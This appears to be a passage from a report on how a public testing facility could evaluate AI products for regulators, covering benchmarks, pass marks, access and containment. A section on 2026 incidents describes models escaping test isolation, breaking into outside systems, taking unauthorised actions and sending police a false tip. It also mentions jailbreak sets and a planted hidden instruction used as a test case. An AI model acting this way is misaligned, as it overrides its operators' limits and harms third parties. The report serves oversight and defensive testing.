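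The standard also requires a decision rule for how the laboratory takes uncertainty into account whenever it states that a product meets or misses a limit. Suppose the supervisor tolerates forbidden promises in at most 1% of refund conversations. The bank's range of 0.2% to 2.4% includes that limit. The bank passes if a product fails only when its whole range is above the limit, but it fails if a product's whole range must be below the limit to pass. The first rule favours the bank and the second favours its customers, so the supervisor should choose between them before the test.

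A larger sample could make the choice unnecessary. If the measured rate stayed at 0.7%, the facility would need about 3,500 independent cases to bring the whole range below 1%. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much harm the promises do.

Accreditation normally covers only the tests that the accreditation body has assessed. It would not mean that the assistant is safe, or that the supervisor asked the right question. Because methods for testing AI change quickly, a facility for AI products would probably need a flexible scope, which some accreditation bodies allow. This lets a laboratory adapt its methods within set limits without a new assessment each time.

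### Retesting after an update

The bank deletes the old brochure and says the problem is solved. The facility first repeats the two failed cases. Singapore AISI recommends this for failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, with repairs and retests continuing until the failures stop. But the bank has seen those two conversations and could have written an instruction that covers only them, so the facility also needs new cases.

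Suppose the facility draws another 300 conversations at random after the repair and finds no failures. The drop from two failures to none is weak evidence that the repair worked. If the repair had changed nothing, two failures among 600 conversations would both fall in the first 300 about one time in four. The complaint cases are more informative because the assistant fails on them much more often. If it failed on 24 of the 60 before the repair and on only one of 60 new cases of the same kind afterwards, chance could hardly explain the difference.

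The Configurator's pilot included a retest of an assistant from an Italian start-up that helps companies assess risks to personal data. The testers first ran StrongReject, a public set of attacks designed to get around a model's safeguards, and a "non-trivial proportion" succeeded. The developers then added guardrails, and the assistant resisted better in the retest. The test report became an appendix to the official report on the trial.

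The pilot is encouraging evidence that a test can lead to a repair before a product goes on sale. But Buscemi and colleagues give no success rates, and the testers used the same public benchmark both times, so the new guardrails may work less well against other attacks. The testers also ran the attacks outside the Configurator and used it only to combine, display and report the results. A retest should also check for new faults. The repair could make the assistant refuse legitimate requests, as the safety reminder did with MedGemma 4B, so the facility includes customers entitled to a refund in the retest and counts how many the assistant turns away.

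The bank will keep changing its assistant after the case is closed, and the facility can't repeat the full test every time. Singapore AISI suggests keeping a regression set, a fixed group of tests to repeat after changes, and deciding in advance which events require a new assessment. The bank could run these tests whenever it edits its documents or instructions and send the results to the supervisor. A new base model or another round of fine-tuning could change any of the assistant's replies, so after either one the facility should draw and score a new random sample itself.

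## How is a benchmark for one sector built, and how is the pass mark set?

The facility's test of the bank's assistant covered only that bank's refund policy. To hold all banks to the same standard, a regulator needs a sector benchmark with tasks drawn from rules that every bank must follow.

### From a legal duty to test cases

Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, is detailed enough to turn into a test. It covers what a bank must do when a customer reports an error, such as an unauthorised payment, a wrong amount or a cash machine that paid out too little. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) sets out the main duties. Customers can report an error orally or in writing, up to 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows it. The bank must start investigating promptly and usually has 10 business days to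 finish. It can take 45 calendar days, or 90 for some payments, if it provisionally credits the account in the meantime. If a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that they did.

An assistant in a banking app handles only the start of this process. It should recognise that a customer is reporting an error, identify the account, immediately pass the report on for investigation and give the right deadlines. It should also recognise messages that aren't error reports, such as a question about a balance.

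In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, reported that some chatbots recognised a dispute only if the customer used particular words. Its *Chatbots in consumer finance* also quotes a customer who was told twice by a bank's chat service that it would open a dispute, but the dispute never appeared. A test should therefore check the bank's records as well as the assistant's reply.

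The official commentary on the rule, CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, is a good source of difficult cases. The hostile cases below are invented.

| Use | What the customer does | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Doesn't recognise a $60 card payment | Pass on an error report |
| Ordinary | Asks whether the rent payment has gone out | Answer without opening a dispute |
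| Difficult | Reports a stolen card and payments made with it, but has no account number | Identify the customer another way and pass on the report |
| Difficult | Reports a wrong payment from an account that is now closed | Pass on the report anyway |
| Difficult | Asks for the record of a transfer without giving a reason | Treat it as an error report, unless the customer clearly wants a copy for tax or personal records |
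| Difficult | Reports an unauthorised payment 70 days after the statement | Avoid saying that the customer must bear the loss, because separate limits on liability still apply |
| Hostile | Claims to work for the bank and orders an immediate refund | Pass on the report but don't pay |
| Hostile | Disputes a payment whose description contains a hidden instruction to close the case | Ignore the instruction and keep the case open |

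People also get some of these wrong. Federal Reserve examiners found institutions that wrongly applied the 60-day deadline to the limits on customers' liability, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*.

The right answer can also differ between banks. A bank may require customers to report errors to a particular phone number or address, as long as it has reasonable procedures for redirecting people who contact it another way. An assistant could therefore be correct to open a dispute at one bank and to give the customer a phone number at another. The benchmark has to accept both, so the testers need to know each bank's arrangements before they score its assistant.

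### Agreeing on the right answers

Several experts should answer each case separately. Suppose two consumer lawyers read 200 messages and decide which ones are error reports. They agree on 180, or 90%. That sounds high, but if each lawyer classifies 160 of the messages as error reports, they would agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

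Here κ is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each lawyer had classified half of the messages as error reports, the same 90% agreement would give a κ of 0.80.

The right way to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. If one lawyer overlooked a line of the commentary, the two lawyers can correct the answer together. If the law is unclear, the regulator has to say how it reads the rule, or the testers should drop the case. In some fields, however, competent professionals simply reach different answers.

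In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much financial analysts differ when valuing the same company. They graded each analyst's spreadsheet as if another analyst's were the answer key, and the median score was 0.33 out of 1. Analysts agreed within the usual tolerance in 66% of comparisons on the risk-free interest rate, which they can look up, but in only 13% on the overall discount rate, which depends on judgement.

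Some benchmarks still rely on one expert's solution. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) drew on seven people from banks, hedge funds and private equity, and a language model checks each answer against parts of the expert's solution. This method works for a figure in a company's accounts, but it would mark many competent analysts wrong on a valuation. It would mostly work for Regulation E, because the deadlines don't depend on anyone's judgement, though deciding whether a vague message is an error report sometimes requires judgement.

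### Three benchmarks in health and finance

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), from a project led from Stanford and Harvard, describes a benchmark built from real requests for advice that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists. It has 100 cases, with identifying details changed, and 1,000 variants altered in ways that shouldn't affect the advice. For each case, three doctors separately rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9, according to whether the benefits outweighed the harms. This produced 12,747 ratings of 4,249 actions. For 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, the three ratings fell within a three-point range, such as 7 to 9. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it so.

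In the main comparison of 24 AI systems, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Four clinical tools that search medical sources had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test, so a benchmark that tested only for dangerous advice would have missed most of them.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 101 doctors wrote plans for these cases. The doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but they often left out good suggestions and scored below the leading models working alone. A model's score is therefore a poor guide to how well doctors will do with it. The trial used the benchmark's own scoring and involved no patients, so it doesn't show whether higher scores lead to fewer injuries.

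In a smaller exercise, the researchers typed cases into clinical products by hand. The results were worse than those from the automated interface for software developers wherever they had both to compare. Some tests took place weeks apart, so the products may have changed, but the gap supports Singapore AISI's advice to test a system the way its users use it.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces τ-Banking, a benchmark close to what a bank regulator would need. It extends τ-bench, a set of tests from Sierra, a company that sells AI customer-service agents. The 97 tasks involve an invented bank with 698 policy documents. An AI agent talks to a simulated customer, finds the relevant rules and changes the bank's records, for example to replace a lost card. The agent passes only if the records end up in the right state. Two reviewers who hadn't written the tasks checked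 every one.

The best model in March 2026, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. No model completed more than 13.4% four times in a row. If every task had the same 25.5% chance of success on each attempt, a model would complete only 0.4% of them four times in a row, so the models must be reliable at some tasks and nearly always fail others. Even when given the necessary documents, the best model completed only 39.7%. In July, *Learning on the Job* (2026) still put the published results at around 25%, though newer models may do much better.

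These scores come without a comparison to real bank customers, and simulated customers could mislead testers, as simulated patients did in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

Lu and colleagues from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the AI company StepFun and other organisations built the third benchmark, GAUGE. It tests how well AI agents value 196 companies from three years of accounts. Software checks whatever has a definite answer, such as whether the balance sheet balances. For some quantities that depend on judgement, an answer passes if it falls within or near the range that professionals use, and a language model grades the reasoning.

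GAUGE has unusually good evidence that its scores reflect skill. Senior analysts averaged 88.3 out of 100, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The best of 24 AI agents, Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4. But a benchmark can rank people by experience without measuring how much money clients would lose by relying on an AI's valuation.

None of the three benchmarks has yet shown that products with higher scores do less harm in use. A public facility could check this by scoring many banks' assistants and then counting the complaints the regulator upholds against each over the following year. If low-scoring assistants had no more upheld complaints per customer than high-scoring ones, the benchmark would probably be measuring the wrong things.

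### Three ways to set a pass mark

A regulator can name failures that are never acceptable, so that a single one fails the product whatever its average score. GAUGE similarly caps the total score for certain failures. One spreadsheet passed 96% of the checks but could score at most 40 because its balance sheet didn't balance in any of the five forecast years. Almost any product built on a language model will make almost any mistake if testers try long enough, so the list of forbidden failures should be short. It works best for failures that ordinary software can prevent, such as a payment into the wrong customer's account.

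Another approach is to require the product to do at least as well as people do now. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of 525 requests from clinicians, physicians scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors, so both would pass. However, Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the cases came from doctors trying to find the models' weaknesses, and that the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. The scores therefore don't show how doctors and the product would compare on everyday questions.

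Whether a system passes also depends on which people the regulator compares it with. Claude Fable 5 would pass GAUGE against the average student and fail against the average junior analyst. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study in Kenya, reviewers rated how well answers followed medical guidelines. Local clinicians averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. A model could easily outscore those clinicians and still fall short of a specialist. The easiest standard to beat is no help at all. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of their cases, more than any AI system did.

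Finally, the regulator can decide how much harm is tolerable and work back to a failure rate. Suppose a bank receives 20,000 error reports a month through its assistant, and a quarter of the customers whose reports go missing never try again. If the regulator decides that at most 50 customers a month may lose money this way, the highest acceptable failure rate is:

50 / (20,000 × 0.25) = 1%

The same product can pass under one of these approaches and fail under another. Suppose the facility gives this bank's assistant 1,000 randomly chosen error reports, and it fails to forward 20. In one of the 20, it wrongly records that the customer has withdrawn the report, which would end the bank's duty to investigate. The regulator lists this as a forbidden failure because the bank could prevent it by making customers press a button to confirm that they are withdrawing a report. The bank's call-centre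 staff handle the same 1,000 reports and fail to forward 50.

| Pass mark | Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never acceptable | No false withdrawals | One | Fail |
| Current practice | Fewer missed reports than staff | 2% against 5% | Pass |
| Harm | At most 1% missed | 2% | Fail |

The 95% range for the assistant is 1.3% to 3.1%, which is above the harm limit and below the staff's range of 3.8% to 6.5%. Chance therefore doesn't explain why the assistant exceeds the limit but does better than the staff.

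At these rates, about 100 customers a month would lose money with the assistant and about 250 with the staff. More customers would therefore lose money if the regulator banned the assistant and the bank went back to its call centre. But if the regulator required only that the assistant beat the staff, it would be accepting errors that break the law thousands of times a year. The comparison with staff is most useful for deciding what to do about a product that fails. The regulator could order the bank to add the confirmation button at once, and let the assistant keep running while the bank brings the rate of missed reports below 1%. It should also ask why the staff do so badly.

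### Faulty answer keys

A benchmark with wrong answers can fail a good product. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time the standard test of AI coding. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of 138 problems that one of its older models hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these problems, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

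The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that rejected correct solutions unless they were written in a particular way. One test required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for things the instructions hadn't asked for. A bank benchmark would have the first fault if it failed an assistant for correctly giving a phone number instead of opening the dispute itself.

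OpenAI audited only problems that its model had struggled with, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole set. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the 500. Even if all the others are sound, a perfect programmer could score as little as 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI also found signs of contamination and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from an independent research institute, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

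Errors in the answer key matter more when the pass mark is strict. If the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 error reports, an assistant that makes no mistakes will appear to fail 2% of the time and miss a 1% limit. The key therefore has to be much more accurate than the products being tested. OpenAI found the faults by looking at problems that models kept failing. A facility could do the same and have new experts review every case that most products get wrong.

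### Graders that share the product's errors

A language model that grades the answers may come from the same family as the model in the product. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models as graders on tasks where software could check their verdicts. Even with such objective criteria, a grader could be more than 50% more likely to pass a wrong answer if it had written the answer itself. Many graders also favoured other models from their own family.

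This bias changed scores by up to 10 points on HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI benchmark for medical conversations. Taking a majority vote of graders from different companies reduced the bias but did not remove it. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 1.1 points on HealthBench Professional, so a similar bias there could easily reverse their order.

A facility can at least avoid grading a product with a model related to the one it runs on, and it can check the grader against experts. Wu and colleagues compared their automatic grader with three doctors on 1,410 items. The grader agreed with the doctors about as closely (κ = 0.80) as the doctors agreed with each other (0.78). Wu and colleagues also tried graders from other companies, and the Claude and Gemini graders still rated OpenAI's models highest.

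### Exam questions and scores at the ceiling

*InclusionMed* (2026), an open project that compares medical AI, reviewed 388 health benchmarks and reran eight of them in full. Scores on three tests of medical knowledge had reached the ceiling, and HealthBench no longer separated the models well. Models do worse at work in a hospital's computer system, and a regulator that relied on exam questions would have missed almost all of this gap. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), agents had to find information in patient records, order treatment and document what they did. The best model in May 2026, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of the tasks on one attempt and succeeded on all three attempts for fewer than a third of them.

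A regulator can sometimes accept a benchmark on which every system scores at or near the maximum. If every bank's assistant handles every ordinary error report correctly, they should all pass. But the regulator then needs harder cases to find out which assistants fail when the customer is confused or the report is unusual.

InclusionMed found no suitable benchmark for AI that helps patients themselves. Of the 338 tasks in its collection that had an identifiable location, 318 were set in the United States, so a European health regulator would have to write many of its own cases.

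### Averages that hide a badly served group

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks just above Grok 4.7 in InclusionMed's overall ranking. But on the psychiatric cases in HealthBench Professional, DeepSeek's model scored 30.0 and Grok scored 62.1. On safety and ethics, DeepSeek's model scored 21.0 and Grok scored 49.1. A psychiatric hospital that chose the higher-ranked model would get the one that did much worse on psychiatric cases.

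The bank's assistant could have a similar problem. The CFPB warned in 2023 that chatbots could be especially hard to use for people with limited English. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 error reports came from such customers, and the assistant missed 11 of those and 9 of the other 900. It still misses 2% overall, but it misses 11% of reports from customers with limited English and 1% of the rest. If staff miss 5% of reports from both groups, the assistant passes the comparison with current practice overall but fails it for customers with limited English, who probably find it hardest to complain again.

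The regulator should therefore apply the pass mark to each important group separately. This makes the test more expensive, because a group with only 100 cases gives an imprecise result. If the system fails 11 of them, its true failure rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 19%. The facility would need to include more cases from small groups than a random sample contains, then weight the results to calculate the overall rate.

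### Who should own the benchmark

The regulator should set the pass mark, because choosing it means deciding how many customers may lose money, and courts and elected politicians can hold a regulator to account for that decision. It should also rule on what the law requires when the experts can't agree. But few regulators have the staff to write and maintain thousands of cases, so the facility should own the cases, the answer key and the scoring software. A standards body could publish the general method, such as how many experts must judge each case, since the method can stay the same across sectors even if the cases differ. Outside experts should audit the answer key so that the facility isn't the only one checking its work.

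Industry groups already have programmes that a regulator could use. MLCommons, an industry association, has announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It plans to let developers practise on private benchmarks during development and then take an official test. A risk label would summarise the results for people without technical training. The programme would also adapt its benchmarks to different regions, languages and industries.

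This has advantages for a regulator, because developers are more likely to fix faults early if they can practise on similar tests, and an international group can share the cost of translation. But some of the backers build the models that the programme would test, and practice can teach a developer to pass the test without making the product safer elsewhere. A general label would also not answer a bank regulator's question, since a model labelled low-risk can still lose an error report.

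The conflict of interest is clearer when a single developer owns the benchmark. OpenAI built HealthBench and HealthBench Professional and uses them to report its own progress, as in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. Outsiders can still learn from these benchmarks, as InclusionMed did by running many companies' models on HealthBench Professional. But a regulator shouldn't use them to decide whether OpenAI's product may be sold, because OpenAI could change the cases or the scoring when its product did badly.

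Companies have knowledge that a facility needs. Banks, for example, have the real messages in which customers report errors, and their staff know which ones cause confusion. They could supply cases and challenge answers they think are wrong, but the regulator would make the final decision. The regulator would also have to tell the facility when a rule changes. If the CFPB changed the 60-day deadline, an assistant that followed the new rule would fail every case still graded by the old one.

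## What access does the facility need, and how does it keep tests contained?

How much access the facility needs to benchmark a bank's assistant depends on the regulator's question. An ordinary account is enough to discover that the assistant misstates the refund rule. To find out why, the facility has to see the bank's records and occasionally the inside of the model. Deeper access lets the facility answer more questions but also gives it more confidential information that it could leak. If the product can act on the outside world, a test can also harm people who aren't involved in the test.

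### Levels of access

Evaluators of frontier models usually speak of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, explains the terms. With black-box access, an evaluator can only ask the model questions and read the answers. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's workings, such as its standing instructions or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the parameters and the training data.

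A product facility needs slightly different categories, because many of a product's faults lie in the system around the model.

| Access | What the facility sees | What it can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a customer | Replies in the app | Whether the assistant misleads people, and whether it serves some groups worse | The cause, and the number of customers affected |
| To records | Logs, instructions, documents, filters and tool permissions | What caused the fault, when it began and whom it affected | What the model learned in training |
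| To the model's internals | Parameters and training data | Whether the training data contained the fault, or personal data that the company had no right to use | How the model will behave in every situation |

The facility can test a product as a customer without the company's help, and the company can't easily substitute a better-behaved version. But Hurel and colleagues, citing earlier research on audits, note that the replies alone can mislead testers about the cause of a fault. Suppose a bank's AI assistant wrongly refuses refunds to customers who write in Polish. The model may be weak in Polish, a filter may misclassify Polish words, or the bank may never have translated its refund policy. The replies could look the same in all three cases, but each fault needs a different fix.

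The bank's logs would usually settle the matter. The supervisor could also use them to find every customer who received the wrong answer, which it must do before it can order compensation. But the bank may not have kept them. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but that rule doesn't cover the bank's assistant. Before announcing an investigation, the supervisor should therefore order the bank to preserve its logs.

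A facility will seldom need the model's internals, because nobody can tell from billions of parameters that an assistant will misquote a refund rule. The training data are more useful, for example for finding a secret trigger like the one Qi and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sometimes the company can run an experiment for the facility, such as swapping the fine-tuned model for the original, without handing over either one.

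### When the company doesn't control the model

Many banks rent a model that runs on a supplier's computers. These banks can give the facility their own instructions, documents, filters and logs, but not the model's parameters or original training data, which they never had. They may not know what filters the supplier applies or whether it has recently changed the model. The facility's daily check questions might reveal a change, but only the supplier could explain it.

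The supervisor may have powers over only the bank, so its access to the supplier may depend on the bank's contract. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required contracts for technology that supports a bank's critical or important functions to give financial supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit. A refund assistant may not support such a function. Without such a clause, the supervisor would have to ask the authority responsible for the model or rely on the supplier's goodwill. If the facility can't get access, its report should say that it found a fault in the product but couldn't establish whether the model caused it.

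### What the company could lose

A company that opens its product to testers risks its trade secrets and its customers' personal data, and the supplier risks a model that may have cost a fortune to train. Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories:

- model theft, by copying the model or training an imitation on its answers
- capability reconstruction, which means learning enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one
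- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden fault
- jailbreaks and other ways around the safeguards
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise, meaning stolen passwords or other login details
- access persistence, when access continues after the test has ended

They treat the use of a model to cause real harm, which they call weaponisation, as a possible outcome.

Some of the threats in the paper have already occurred. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In August 2025, Google reported that thieves had stolen the login tokens of Drift, an AI chatbot that companies connect to their customer databases, and used them to take large amounts of customer data. Other threats are hypothetical, because companies disclose few incidents.

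The paper's matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that access, and a low rating means the access contributes only indirectly. This selection from the matrix has a dash where no rating is given.

| Access | Model theft | Bypassed safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
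| Seeing settings | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Using tools and connections | – | Medium | – | High |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |

The ratings come mainly from expert judgement. RUSI consulted 39 people, including staff of AI companies, evaluators and security specialists, either individually or at three online workshops between October and December 2025. Participants and other experts reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project. The ratings, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, cover only independent evaluators of closed frontier models, not regulators or specialised products.

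Some of the matrix's risk ratings are probably too high for a product already on sale. Anyone with an account can question the bank's assistant, so the facility's questions add little to the risk that someone will imitate the model. But the matrix's high risk rating for accidental exposure of evaluation data and results fully applies to a product facility, because a list of attacks that made the assistant pay out money would be very useful to a fraudster.

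### Protecting the company's secrets

Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual safeguards for every category of risk except model manipulation. To prevent model theft, they suggest logs of each session, security screening of staff, a contractual duty to destroy data afterwards, and secure computing environments from which nobody can export the model. To protect against stolen credentials, they recommend hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, and giving each person only the access they need.

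They make the developer responsible for every technical safeguard. That suits an evaluator who works with the developer by agreement, but not a regulator, because a bank that runs the secure environment and logs each session can read the facility's questions and tune its assistant to them. The facility should therefore ask most of its questions from its own computers and keep its own log, which the bank can inspect after the test.

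Testing on the company's premises makes more sense for material that shouldn't leave the building. Inspectors could read a bank's customer conversations in a secure room there and take away only counts and extracts without names. They could also examine a supplier's model on the supplier's own machines. The supplier could load a different model, so the inspectors should check that the model they test gives similar answers to the one customers use.

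An independent evaluator can protect secrets by contract, but a facility that investigates an unwilling company may have no contract with it. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring everyone involved in applying the Act, which would include a testing facility and its contractors, to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. If a bank might appeal, for example, they might have to keep the evidence until the appeal ends.

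Article 78 does not stop authorities from sharing information with each other or issuing warnings. A supervisor could announce that a bank's assistant misstates customers' rights and still keep the bank's instructions to it confidential. But the article covers only work under the AI Act. The refund investigation is based on consumer law, so the supervisor would need to use the confidentiality rules in that law or in banking law. Data protection law would also apply to the customers' conversations.

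### The testing incidents of 2026

RUSI's matrix covers people who misuse their access and mistakes that expose secrets. Hurel and colleagues mention that a model can itself misbehave during a test, but they mostly don't address this risk. They published in May 2026, and by the autumn three organisations had reported that models under test had reached real systems, though all three were testing models or agents, not products for a regulator.

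In July, several OpenAI models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet while OpenAI was measuring their hacking abilities. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model did most of this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, with the benefit of hindsight, and calculates that the version in use by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

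OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it runs tests with tools on a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also isolating its test computers more strictly and restricting their internet access. After a very serious alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in its own July tests, partly so they could download the tools they needed. Agents began taking unauthorised actions on 25 July. The institute noticed on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no resulting harm, partly because someone outside the institute recognised malicious code and rejected it. The institute now wants a specific reason before it gives a test internet access. It is also adding finer controls on what agents can reach, and monitoring that can block an action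 as it happens.

Tasks that were impossible, or seemed to be, contributed to both July incidents. Some of the institute's instructions wrongly led agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The institute now checks that its tasks are solvable, and OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. A product facility should let a product give up, and should record that as a result.

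Anthropic's first incidents show the danger of relying on a contractor. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests that one outside partner had built. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but that a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases because it left out some tests with internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. A facility that uses contractors should check for itself that a test environment is sealed before it puts a product inside, and should keep records of every run in one place.

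After these incidents, Anthropic built software that looks for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. When the software finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains. Anthropic also paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

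On 9 October, Anthropic reported a milder group of unintended actions on live websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

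According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude sent a false tip through a website on 18 July, but the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models.

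The false tip may be the most relevant of these incidents for a product facility, because it didn't involve a hacking test. Many AI assistants are meant to fill in forms on websites. A facility testing one could easily send a hotel a false booking or a doctor the details of an invented patient, even if the product did exactly what its maker intended.

### Sealed copies and real use

A sealed copy of a product can't contact anyone, so the facility can attack it freely. Sealing the bank's assistant makes the test only slightly less realistic, because the facility can supply the bank's documents and an imitation refund tool. An assistant that books flights is harder to test realistically this way. On the live web, prices change while it works, pages fail to load and a site may contain hostile text, whereas imitation websites contain only the problems that the facility thought to include.

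A model may also behave differently if it recognises that the test environment is an imitation. The UK institute couldn't establish when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world. A flight assistant might spend a customer's money more freely if the airline's website looked fake, and the test would then overstate the danger.

Product tests start out safer than the July tests because they leave the product's safeguards on. In a test that OpenAI designed after its incident, a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. But agents took unauthorised actions in about 8% of the UK institute's runs. If ordinary safeguards cut that rate by a factor of 100, a facility would still expect about one such run in 1,500 tests. This is only an illustration, since the two figures come from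 different models and tasks, but it shows why a large test needs containment even if the product seems safe.

The facility can give the assistant access to the live web in stages. It might start with recorded web pages, then let the assistant read a short list of live sites while blocking form submissions and payments. It could finish with a few real bookings, with the airline's agreement and a staff member approving each payment. If the assistant chose the wrong flight in 20 of 1,000 sealed tests and 8 of 100 live ones, the sealed tests would probably be missing something, because chance would rarely produce such a large gap. The facility could study the eight live failures, add their causes to the imitation websites, and rerun those cases as often as it needs without involving the airline.

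## How much of its methods should the facility publish?

A bank that fails the facility's test will want to see the questions, and other banks will want to see them before their own tests. The facility could publish everything in advance, including the answer key, or keep everything secret except the results, and there are good reasons for both.

### The case for publishing

Companies can prepare only for requirements they know about. If a bank's engineers can read that an assistant must open a dispute when a customer reports a stolen card, they can make sure theirs does before anyone loses money. A regulator should welcome this, because preventing a fault helps customers more than catching it later.

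Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes in the test. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) rechecked thousands of questions from MMLU, the public exam on which MMLU-Pro is based. It found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined and estimated an error rate of about 6.5% for the whole exam. Developers had been using the exam to compare their models for years. If the questions had been secret, only the exam's makers could have found the mistakes.

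A bank may also challenge an order to withdraw its assistant in court. The judge would have to decide whether the regulator had good grounds, which is hard without knowing how the facility chose its cases and counted the failures. If every bank faces the same published procedure, anyone, including competitors and customers, can check whether the facility was more lenient with a bank that has friends in government.

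### The case for secrecy

A good score on known questions may show only that the company prepared for those questions, even if it didn't cheat. Suppose a bank's engineers test its AI assistant on 500 published cases and fix each failure until it handles all 500. The assistant may have improved much less on the messages customers actually send. The facility can use a random sample to judge the assistant's other conversations only if the assistant treats the sampled cases like any others, which is no longer true after such practice.

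Some test material is dangerous to publish. Fraudsters could try the facility's most successful attacks on other banks' assistants, which might have the same weakness. Real messages from customers mention debts, illnesses and divorces, and a neighbour might recognise the writer even without a name. If the facility published such messages, banks and customers would probably stop supplying them. The facility's files also contain company secrets that it has to protect.

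### What Volkswagen did with a predictable test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measured cars' exhaust in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test. According to the EPA's violation notice of 18 September 2015, it did so from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had sold almost half a million of these cars in the United States, and about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

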